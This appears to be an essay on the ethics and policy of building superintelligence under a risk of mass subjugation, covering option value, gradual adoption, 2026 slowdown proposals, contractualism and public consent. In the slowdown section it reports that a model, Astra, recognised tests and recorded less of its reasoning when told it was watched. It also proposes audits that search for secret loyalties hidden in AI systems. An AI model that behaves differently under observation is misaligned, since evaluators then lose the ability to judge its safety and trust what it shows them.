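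The number of options also differs. McMahan (1986) pointed out that no nuclear policy offered a plain choice between Soviet domination and nuclear war, and going ahead and declining don't offer one either. A government can also build some systems and not others, or try to negotiate limits with its rivals. Each of these options changes the chance of both disasters, and ranking ten policies may be harder than ranking two.

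Kavka's case was also entirely about avoiding harm. At best, deterrence would let life go on as before, whereas the gamble is attractive because it could make the future much better than the present. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka argues that preventing an enormous and unjust disaster can override other moral considerations, even when nobody can calculate reliable expected utilities. But he limits this to preventing harm, because he finds it highly questionable to do one person a serious injustice so that others can benefit. His reasoning could support a government that builds advanced AI because it honestly believes that declining is more likely to end in subjugation, but not one that could safely decline and goes ahead for the sake of wealth and longer lives.

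## Waiting and keeping the choice open

The decision rules so far are for a government choosing with the knowledge it has today. It may also be able to wait, learn more and then choose. It can often still go ahead after waiting, but it cannot reverse a decision that has brought about lasting subjugation.

### Option value

**Option value** is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied the idea to the development of wild land, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that could become farmland. The income from crops is known, but the forest's value is uncertain because it may contain valuable genetic information. An owner who clears the forest now can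 never get it back, but if she waits to learn what it is worth, she can still clear it if it proves worthless.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a technology has a 60% chance of turning out well, which is worth 100, and a 40% chance of turning out badly, which is worth −100. Going ahead today has an expected value of 20. The government could instead wait a year, run a test, and withdraw if the result is bad. Waiting would lose 10 in value, and withdrawing is worth 0.

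If the test reveals everything, the government goes ahead only in the good cases, so waiting is worth (60% × 100) − 10 = 50. If the test detects half the bad cases and never gives a false alarm, a 20% chance of disaster remains, so waiting is worth 60 − 20 − 10 = 30. If the test is useless, the government faces the same gamble as before and is 10 worse off.

| Share of bad cases the test catches | Value of waiting | Value of going ahead now | Better choice |
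|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | Go ahead now |
| A quarter | 20 | 20 | Equal |
| Half | 30 | 20 | Wait |
| All | 50 | 20 | Wait |

Waiting is therefore better if the test detects more than a quarter of the bad cases and gives no false alarms. False alarms raise that threshold because they lead the government to abandon a good technology. If the test detects half the bad cases, waiting is better only if the test wrongly flags fewer than one in six of the good ones.

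Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, measures option value as the expected gain from choosing after learning the truth instead of choosing on today's averages. In this example, a government can expect 60 if it learns the truth first, before subtracting any losses from the delay, and 20 if it has to choose on the averages, so the option is worth 40. Option value can't be negative, because people can ignore what they learn. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used the averages and left the option out. Even a risk-neutral government, which cares only about expected value, should accept some loss to keep the choice open if it will learn enough.

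If the bad outcome is worth −1,000 instead of −100, going ahead today has an expected value of −340, so the government should decline unless a test can reassure it. Waiting for the test is then better than declining at once only if the test catches more than 87.5% of the bad cases. The worse subjugation would be, the larger the share of bad cases the test has to catch. How bad the outcome is can also matter more than option value. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but mattered much less than factors such as the forests' value to the rest of the world.

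### When waiting does not pay

Waiting has option value only if people learn something that could change their decision. Researchers can test whether an AI system obeys its instructions, but the only way to find out how a president would behave with an army that always obeyed him may be to give him one.

Delay can also be irreversible. The OECD notes that governments that put off action on global warming avoid spending money they could not recover, but the planet warms while they wait. In Bostrom's timing model, delaying AI is irreversible for the people who die before it can help them. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues that reversibility is a matter of degree and warns that people who delay sometimes miss the best moment to act.

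Finally, a rival might build the technology first and seize power while the government waits. Suppose that outcome is also worth −100. If the delay will bring full knowledge, waiting is still better than going ahead as long as the chance of a rival takeover is below about 19%. If the test will catch only half the bad cases, that chance has to be below about 7%.

The case for waiting is most secure when the choice is all or nothing. When people can choose how much to do, economists disagree about whether the prospect of learning more should make them do less at first. In one example, a firm buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price may lead it to buy more machines or fewer, depending partly on how easily workers can replace machines. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility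 Effect*, argue that the principle of keeping options open still holds in most such examples, because the most flexible choice is not always the smallest one.

A ministry that waits two years to act on AI, without hiring anyone who understands the systems, may end up with fewer options than it has now. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and lose the ability to control the technology if they act too late. It recommends that they start building now the capacity to govern AI, whether or not the technology proves dangerous.

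### Gradual adoption

Governments can also allow a new technology gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that adopted it could not switch back. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The best policy is therefore to start with the sectors where the harm would be smallest and add others as confidence grows.

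In their numerical example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If so, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average and traps half the sectors using the technology, with damage of one to five times a sector's output. The estimated chance of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

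In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster growth in a technology's abilities can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. They assume that the damage grows along with the abilities, so a faster-growing technology would do more harm. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little of it. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, however, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

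Private companies adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the harm. One remedy is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. By this reasoning, a government might let AI systems read hospital scans decades before it let them command soldiers.

The model fits subjugation less well in other respects. It leaves out rival countries that might adopt the technology first. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same speed however widely they use the technology, though they note that early use might teach people more or increase the danger. Twenty years without an AI-enabled coup would be weak evidence of safety if armies had used only human soldiers during that time. In the model, one sector may be unable to give up the technology while another switches back, but a ruler who had seized the state could stop every sector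 from switching back.

A regulator may not know how or how quickly people will learn about a technology's dangers. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) looks for the policy that guarantees the best result under any learning process. That policy can be as simple as a fixed tax on risky research and a strict limit on experiments.

### The long reflection

Some philosophers would wait much longer. Toby Ord and William MacAskill have discussed a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters. People would then spend perhaps centuries working out what kind of future they wanted before doing anything irreversible.

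By waiting, people would mainly learn about values. They might settle whether a willing digital servant is wronged, or whether comfortable subjugation is as bad as defenders of freedom believe. The history of slavery gives some reason to expect progress on such questions. Few Europeans publicly condemned slavery in 1700, so a permanent world constitution written that year would probably have allowed it.

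Keeping the choice open would require someone to stop everyone who did not want to wait. An authority able to prevent every irreversible step for centuries would hold the power that makes people fear subjugation, and it would have to surrender that power at the end. It could also influence the debate so that people concluded they still needed it. MacAskill describes a related "lock-in paradox," in which people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in.

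A longer wait is much more dangerous. If the authority had a 0.1% chance each year of making its rule permanent, the risk would be about 2% over 20 years but 39% over 500. What people learned in the later centuries of the wait would have to be very valuable to justify the added risk.

A narrower agreement might not need a world ruler. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, twelve countries set aside their disputes over territory, banned military bases on the continent and let one another inspect their stations. The treaty has lasted, but no signatory could have gained much by breaking it, whereas a country that secretly built superintelligence might gain a great deal.

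Inspectors could look for the large data centres used to train the most capable AI systems, without watching everybody. But they would have to search more widely as training methods improved. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls to about a third each year. If that continued through a five-year pause, developers would need only about 1/243 as much. An agreement that began by inspecting a few large data centres might therefore need to limit research too, or make inspections increasingly intrusive.

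### The 2026 proposals to slow down

The proposals debated in 2026 were much more modest. Employees of AI companies argued for a slower pace in their July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei did so in September. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks slowing down could gain a year or two. Researchers would use that time to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend, to understand how they work inside, and to test them.

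Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that companies could stop building more powerful AI systems tomorrow while people went on finding uses for today's. People would lose whatever only the more powerful systems could provide, but they would keep the benefits of the AI they already have.

Gan, an economist, asks how productive safety research would have to be to make use of the extra time. His figures come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured the most important one. In his model, the final stage of development takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. A regulator wants to keep the danger to around 1% a month, but can delay development by at most 12 months before a rival might catch up.

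To meet the limit with the final system, researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If a company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months, and the whole task about 17 months. Since 30 months are available, the regulator can keep to both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan's central figure. In his preferred plan, the company concentrates on safety first and catches up on development later. If research is just productive enough for that plan, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

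Gan's catastrophe is a loss of control to machines. Rule by machines would also be mass subjugation, so research that prevents it is relevant to the gamble. But an AI system that reliably obeys its controllers is also more useful to a tyrant. The table uses the middle set of rough inputs from the earlier estimate, for a world that builds superintelligence. Under the table's assumptions, when the system does not do what its controllers intend, machines rule in a quarter of cases and everyone dies in the rest. When fewer than 25 people gain control, the assumed chance of mass subjugation is 60%. The figures for the effects of delay are invented.

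| | No delay | Delay improves alignment | Delay also makes it harder to seize power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence does what its controllers intend | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| If so, fewer than 25 people gain control | 23% | 23% | 15% |
| Everyone dies | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Machines subjugate people | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| People subjugate people | 8% | 11% | 7% |
| **Mass subjugation in total** | **18%** | **16%** | **12%** |

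If people use the time gained by waiting only to improve alignment, the chance of extinction halves but the chance of subjugation hardly changes, because humans seize power in some of the futures where machines would have. To make subjugation much less likely, people would also have to make power harder to seize.

The timing of a pause also matters. Gan separates the danger of operating the current system from the danger of moving to a stronger one. A pause removes only the second. If a president already had machines that could replace his soldiers, and there were a 0.5% chance each month that he would use them to stay in power, the risk over a year's pause would be about 6%. Bostrom often favours a pause between finishing a superintelligence and releasing it. That would be a good time for safety tests, but it would be dangerous to leave a few people in sole possession of the system during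 it. An earlier pause would carry less of this risk.

In his Hinton Lectures in November 2026, Christiano argued for slowing down partly to make stopping possible later. He thinks companies should probably slow down until they have the security, governance and risk management to halt at the most dangerous moment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Christiano, in an interview that month, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down. Christiano fears that if a company held back a very powerful system for safety reasons, someone might steal it. The company would then be racing the thief, and waiting would be too risky.

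Better security would reduce both dangers because it could keep a dictator from stealing an obedient superintelligence and a reckless developer from stealing a dangerous one. Better risk assessment might show whether a system was likely to seize power for itself, but not whether its owners would use it to seize power.

Today's tests may miss many dangerous systems. Rodriguez reports that Astra, one of OpenAI's models, could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A dangerous system could pass by behaving well whenever it recognises a test. Time spent on tests that systems cannot recognise might therefore be worth a lot, but only if companies would act on the results.

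### The case against slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown point to the benefits of superintelligence and argue that the United States cannot let China build it first. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported both arguments in November 2026, along with the reply that China also fears the technology and might negotiate. Christiano himself told an audience that refusing to use advanced AI is risky when other companies and countries are using it, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

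The argument about China gets stronger the longer the pause lasts. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A pause of a few months would therefore be much less risky than one of five years, unless the rival joined in or stole the leader's systems. Mowshowitz thinks that people worry far too much about rivals overtaking the leading companies by their own efforts, and that theft is the more serious problem.

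Companies have their own reasons not to stop first. Rodriguez explains that a company which holds back may lose customers, investors and researchers to its competitors. OpenAI's 2025 safety rules allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. In mid-November, *AI #195*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Laws could remove the disadvantage of stopping first, at least among companies in the same country. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist.

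Other critics think the debate is about the wrong danger. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who does not expect superintelligence and blames the people who control the technology. If she is right, a year of research on controlling superintelligence would achieve little, and the time might be much better spent passing laws on surveillance and automated weapons.

People could learn some useful things about human seizures of power in that time. One team could hide a secret loyalty in an AI system and ask auditors to find it. After enough trials, the share of loyalties found would give a rough estimate of how often such audits succeed, although a real plotter might hide the loyalty better. Governments could also run exercises to test whether a court could stop an automated police force that a minister had ordered to carry on.

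Agreements on sharing power may take longer than a year or two. Ireland first proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958, but countries did not sign one until 1968. MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreements to share power after AI overtakes people will be feasible only if work on them begins before AI speeds up research. A country that does not yet know whether it will win the race has reason to insist that the winner share power, but it loses that reason once it is clearly ahead.

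## Taking the risk on behalf of others

Governments would negotiate any agreement to share power, and most of the people living under it would have no part in the talks. Most people would also have no part in a decision to go ahead with superintelligence. Haggstrom objected that whoever made that decision would be choosing for everyone, and his objection would apply even if going ahead were a good gamble.

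A simple rule would be that nobody may expose others to a risk of serious harm without their consent. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think this rule explains why the leading mountaineer should turn back, though they do not claim that people really have such a duty. If people did, nobody would be allowed to drive to work, because every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without their consent. So consent can't always be necessary, but people who impose a risk still need a justification that they could offer to those who bear it.

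### Shared fates and sacrifices

In some gambles, either nearly everyone ends up free or nearly everyone ends up subjugated. In others, some people gain their freedom because others lose theirs.

Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973) is about a sacrifice of the second kind. Omelas is a prosperous city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. The citizens keep the child hungry and filthy in a locked basement room, and if anyone brought it out and comforted it, the city's good fortune would end that day. Everyone learns about the child while young. Most come to accept the arrangement, but a few leave the city and never return.

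The Omelas story is a powerful objection to the idea that enough happiness can make up for one person's misery, but it is a poor model for a gamble in which everyone shares one fate. In Omelas, the others' happiness depends on the child's suffering, whereas a free future would not require anyone's subjugation, and a world tyranny would leave hardly anyone free. The citizens of Omelas also run no risk of taking the child's place, while people who accept a shared gamble could lose their own freedom. Citizens who object can leave Omelas, which would be impossible under a regime that ruled everywhere.

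Some versions of the gamble do resemble Omelas. One country might make itself secure by conquering others, or people might live freely off the work of digital minds kept in misery. Even when most people share the same fate, those deciding whether to take the gamble may not. The head of an AI company might expect to be among the rulers if power ended up in a few hands, and would then have much less to lose than everyone else.

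### Justifying a risk to each person

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed **contractualism**, the view that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principle allowing it. Each person may object only on their own behalf, and contractualists do not add up the objections of different people. They would save one woman from a fatal illness rather than spare any number of people a mild headache, because no single headache sufferer has a complaint as strong as hers.

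When nobody knows who will be harmed, contractualists disagree about which complaints to compare. The **ex ante** form looks at each person's prospects before the outcome is known. The **ex post** form looks at the outcome and asks what anyone could say to the people who end up worst off. Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defended the ex ante form. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, criticised it, using Frick's own example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

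- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
- Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children in full health, but 1,000 children, whose names the doctors already know, will die.

Suppose full health is worth 10 to a child called Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Her prospects are worth 9.99 with Vaccine 2 and 8 with Vaccine 1, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2, and the same goes for every other child. Frick favours Vaccine 2 because the doctors could tell each child, including those who die, that they had done what was best for that child given what they knew. He rejects Vaccine 3 because they could not say this to the 1,000 known victims. The ex post form favours Vaccine 1 because about a thousand children will almost certainly die if the doctors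 use Vaccine 2, and each of them will have a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg.

The same tests apply to the gamble on a free future. Suppose again that a free future is worth 100 to each person, the baseline 10 and subjugation −100, and that the risk of subjugation is 20%. Each person's prospects are worth 60 if the government goes ahead and 10 if it declines, so by the ex ante test nobody has a complaint against going ahead.

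The ex post test compares a subjugated person's loss of 110 with the loss of 90 to someone who misses a free future. If it ignores how likely those losses are, it forbids the gamble, even at a risk of one in a billion. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, makes a similar complaint about many of the principles contractualists have proposed. She argues that some of them add up harms under another name, and that the rest "would rule out all action" if people applied them to everyday risks.

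Rüger answers that ex post contractualists don't have to ignore probabilities. One way to include them is to multiply each complaint by the chance that anybody will have it. The table shows the results for the shared gamble and for two ways of sacrificing a fifth of the population.

| | Everyone shares one fate | A fifth lose their freedom, nobody knows who | A fifth lose their freedom, everybody knows who |
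|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Allowed (60 against 10) | Allowed (60 against 10) | Forbidden (victims lose 110, others gain 90) |
| Ex post, ignoring probabilities | Forbidden (110 against 90) | Forbidden (110 against 90) | Forbidden (110 against 90) |
| Ex post, counting probabilities | Allowed (22 against 72) | Forbidden (110 against 90) | Forbidden (110 against 90) |

If everyone shares one fate, the chance that somebody ends up subjugated is the same as each person's chance. So the ex ante test and the ex post test that counts probabilities agree, and both allow the gamble up to a risk of 45%, the break-even probability for these values. They disagree only when the gamble is certain to have victims whom nobody can yet identify.

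Rüger's main objection to Frick concerns such victims. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of which are made of extra-heavy glass. You must let him shoot at either the weak box, killing the person inside, or the other 25, whose occupants will survive but be permanently disfigured. If full health is worth 10, disfigurement 9.5 and death 0, and you can see a woman called Zeta in the weak box, both forms of contractualism imply that you should protect her.

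Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage's prospects are worth 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so under the ex ante form you should let him shoot at the weak box and kill the person inside. Rüger can't see why making the glass opaque should matter. One person would still die to spare 25 others a much smaller harm, which is the kind of trade contractualists set out to forbid.

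The same reasoning could justify founding Omelas. Suppose the citizens choose one newborn in 10,000 by lot to be kept in the basement. That child's life is worth −1,000, the other lives in Omelas are worth 100 each, and life in an ordinary city is worth 60. Before the draw, each newborn's prospects are worth 99.89, far better than in an ordinary city. Frick's defenders could answer that the citizens must also justify what they do after the draw, when they know who the child is, and that they could not justify to that child another day in the basement. This answer works for Omelas because the citizens can open the door. It is less helpful for a gamble that leads to lasting subjugation, because the people who took the risk may have no power to free the victims afterwards.

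Two other philosophers try to improve on both forms. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live with. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting a complaint only for objective chance, not for people's ignorance. On that view, the person in the weak box has a full complaint even when nobody knows who that is. But whether a new AI system will obey its makers may depend on facts about its design that are already settled. The objective chance of disaster would then be close to 0% or 100%, and the people deciding would not know which.

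Society also tolerates many everyday risks partly because victims receive compensation, as when a driver's insurance pays an injured pedestrian. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, ex ante contractualism can't explain why anyone owes victims this compensation. Whatever the explanation, it is hard to see who would compensate the subjects of a permanent tyranny, since their rulers would control the courts and the money. The gamble therefore lacks this part of the usual justification for imposing risks.

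### When people have different amounts to lose

So far we have assumed that everyone has the same prospects, but people differ in how good their lives already are. Suppose the baseline is worth 80 to a healthy woman in a rich democracy and 0 to a man with an incurable disease. At a 20% risk of subjugation, going ahead is worth 60 to each, so she loses 20 and he gains 60. His claim is stronger, so the ex ante form supports going ahead. At a 40% risk, going ahead is worth only 20 to each, so she loses 60 and he gains 20. Her claim is now stronger, so the ex ante form supports keeping the baseline. Their claims are equal at a 30% risk.

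This result holds however many healthy and sick people there are, so at a 20% risk, one sick man's claim would outweigh the claims of 8 billion healthy people. Frick accepts that this is a problem for his theory when the numbers are large. In one of his examples, a mining company can either rescue a trapped miner, Jones, or spend the money on making the mine safer, which would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners. Frick would rescue Jones, although the safety work would save two lives on average. But if there were 1,000 other miners, and the safety work would save 20 lives on average, he concedes that his theory "goes too far", and he would bring in other principles that count the total loss of life.

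That concession matters for the gamble because the number of people at stake is as large as it could be. A contractualist who lets totals override individual claims in large cases comes close to weighing the gamble by expected value. Rüger suspects that a theory with so many exceptions is no longer worth much on its own. It still seems useful for identifying the people with the most to lose and requiring that the gamble be justified to them in particular.

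### Children, future people and digital minds

Many of the people put at risk are unable to consent. Parents consent to operations for their children, but they are supposed to consider only the child's good. A parent deciding about superintelligence also has their own interests at stake.

Suppose safe AI would add 20 years to everyone's life and unsafe AI would kill everyone immediately. A man with 10 years left would raise his life expectancy by accepting any risk below 67%. His granddaughter, who is too young to vote and has 75 years left, would raise hers only if the risk were below 21%. If the danger is lifelong subjugation instead, she would probably live under it for longer than he would.

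Future people raise a further difficulty, because a decision about AI will affect who is born. A woman born under a future tyranny might never have existed if people had declined the gamble. She has no prospects to compare, so the ex ante form does not apply to her. Under the ex post form, we can at least consider what anyone could say to her. "Otherwise you would not exist" may be true, but it is a poor defence. In 1982 Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who conceive a child in order to sell it to a slaveholder. They could tell the child the same thing, and hardly anyone would think this excused them.

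Some governments appoint officials to speak for future people. Wales, for example, has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. Future people cannot choose or dismiss the commissioner, who has to guess what they would want. The commissioner can more safely assume that they would want the power to change what earlier generations left them, whatever else they valued.

A company can't ask digital minds for consent before creating them, and if it asks afterwards, it may already have designed them to say yes. Their agreement would justify little, like the contentment of the citizens in *Brave New World*, who were conditioned to be content. If digital minds can suffer, they are also the most likely to end up like the child in Omelas, whose misery the city's happiness depends on, because people could profit from their work without ever meeting them.

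### Who frames the choice

So far, a small number of researchers, companies and officials have described the options and estimated the risks, although almost everyone else could be asked too. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the study of threats to humanity's future has depended too much on an unusual set of values, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". Its supporters believe that technologically enhanced people could live far better lives than ours, that the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing, and that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now.

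Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers said they judged acts by their consequences. Supporters of human enhancement seem even less typical of humanity. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp point out that most of the field's researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that billionaires provide much of the money.

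These values can determine whether someone takes the gamble before anyone has estimated a probability. Bostrom's early definition of existential catastrophe includes failing to reach "technological maturity", so a billion years of sustainable, equal life without much new technology would count as a catastrophe. On the scale used here, someone who accepts that definition gives the baseline a very low value, which makes a larger risk worth taking. Someone who would be happy with those billion years could agree with every probability estimate and still decline the gamble.

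Cremer and Kemp grant that an unpopular view may be correct, but they want researchers to separate the study of what might kill people from the question of which futures are worth having. They also want a much wider range of people to decide which risks to take. Their description fits some arguments for going ahead better than others. Bostrom's 2026 paper, for example, counts only people now alive, so it does not rely on the value of huge future populations, although it still assumes that people want to live for centuries.

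Émile Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, more directly accuses AI companies of talking about respect for democracy while releasing extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. The companies could reply that hundreds of millions of people choose to use their products and that elected governments allow them to operate. The first reply is weak, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not agreed to a risk of dictatorship, and people who never use one bear the same risk. The second is stronger within the United States, but Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, and people elsewhere did not elect the US government.

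### Replies to the demand for public consent

If 60% of people voted to accept the gamble, they would impose it on the other 40%. This is less serious when everyone shares one fate, because the majority then bears the risk it votes for and has a reason to be careful. If the gamble instead sacrifices some people for the benefit of others, a majority could vote itself the benefits and leave the losses to a minority, as in Omelas. A vote to accept a risk is therefore much better evidence that the risk is justified if the voters would share the worst outcome.

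A public that votes against taking the risk also imposes risks on people who disagree. A patient who never consented to a pause could die during it of a disease that AI might have cured, and a country that held back could fall under a foreign ruler who went ahead. Consent therefore can't be a condition only for going ahead, and requiring everyone's consent for both choices would rule out both. But this doesn't make the two choices equal, since declining is usually easier to reverse.

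Voters also need time to understand what they are deciding. Before its 2018 abortion referendum, Ireland gave 99 randomly selected citizens several months to study the law. Voters chose to change the law by about two to one, and later voters could reverse that decision. Cremer and Kemp favour this kind of deliberation over relying on surveys alone. In 2021, a Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world discussed the climate crisis in a similar way, but nobody has held a worldwide referendum.

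### What polls and petitions have found

Most of the available polls cover only Americans. In July and August 2025, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) asked 1,509 adults about "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last until there were stronger regulations. The answers were:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
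| Strongly favour | 36.1% |
| Somewhat favour | 30.6% |
| Not sure | 16.9% |
| Somewhat oppose | 11.3% |
| Strongly oppose | 5.0% |

A poll of 2,000 adults that autumn gave similar results. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% wanted nobody to build superhuman AI, either at all or before there was proof that it was safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted development to go "as quickly as possible", and 73% wanted it to be slow and heavily regulated. When asked who should determine the path of advanced AI, respondents put international scientific organisations first and national government agencies a close second. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, so its results call for some caution, but Verasight's figures support the same conclusion.

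Opinion was no more relaxed a year later. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% described the pace of AI development as "too fast", 27% as "about right" and 8% as "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) describes an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI and 50% said AI was good for them personally.

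CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans preferred to slow AI development but not stop it. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June, found that a majority preferred measures to make AI safe to either a complete ban or leaving companies alone.

None of these questions describes the gamble on freedom. An AI system can be "safe and controllable" and "under human control" while the human in control is a dictator. The closest result comes from a March 2025 YouGov poll, cited by the Future of Life Institute, in which 74% of American adults were concerned that AI would concentrate power in technology companies, compared with 37% who were concerned that it might end the human race. That is evidence that people fear concentrated power, but it does not show how large a risk of it they would accept for much longer lives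 or greater wealth.

The best-known appeal for public consent, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad agreement among scientists that people can build it safely and controllably. The first signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement's page shows 71,390 signatures, while the institute's list of open letters shows 134,015. Either figure is a tiny share of the world's population, and people who sign a petition are not a representative sample of it.

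In the press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, complained that "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". He added that the institute had asked, but it asked only 2,000 Americans. The statement also does not define "strong public buy-in". It does not specify a threshold, which countries count, who would measure support, or whether the public could later withdraw it. The requirement is still valuable because it is the only part of the statement that a well-controlled tyranny might fail to satisfy.

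Public support could also change for bad reasons. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) borrows a distinction between choosing a life-changing future and drifting into it through habit or circumstance. Ji warns that AI systems can make drifting feel like choosing, because they influence which futures people find realistic or desirable. If most voters got their information from the companies' own systems, a later majority for superintelligence would be weaker evidence of consent than the same majority today.
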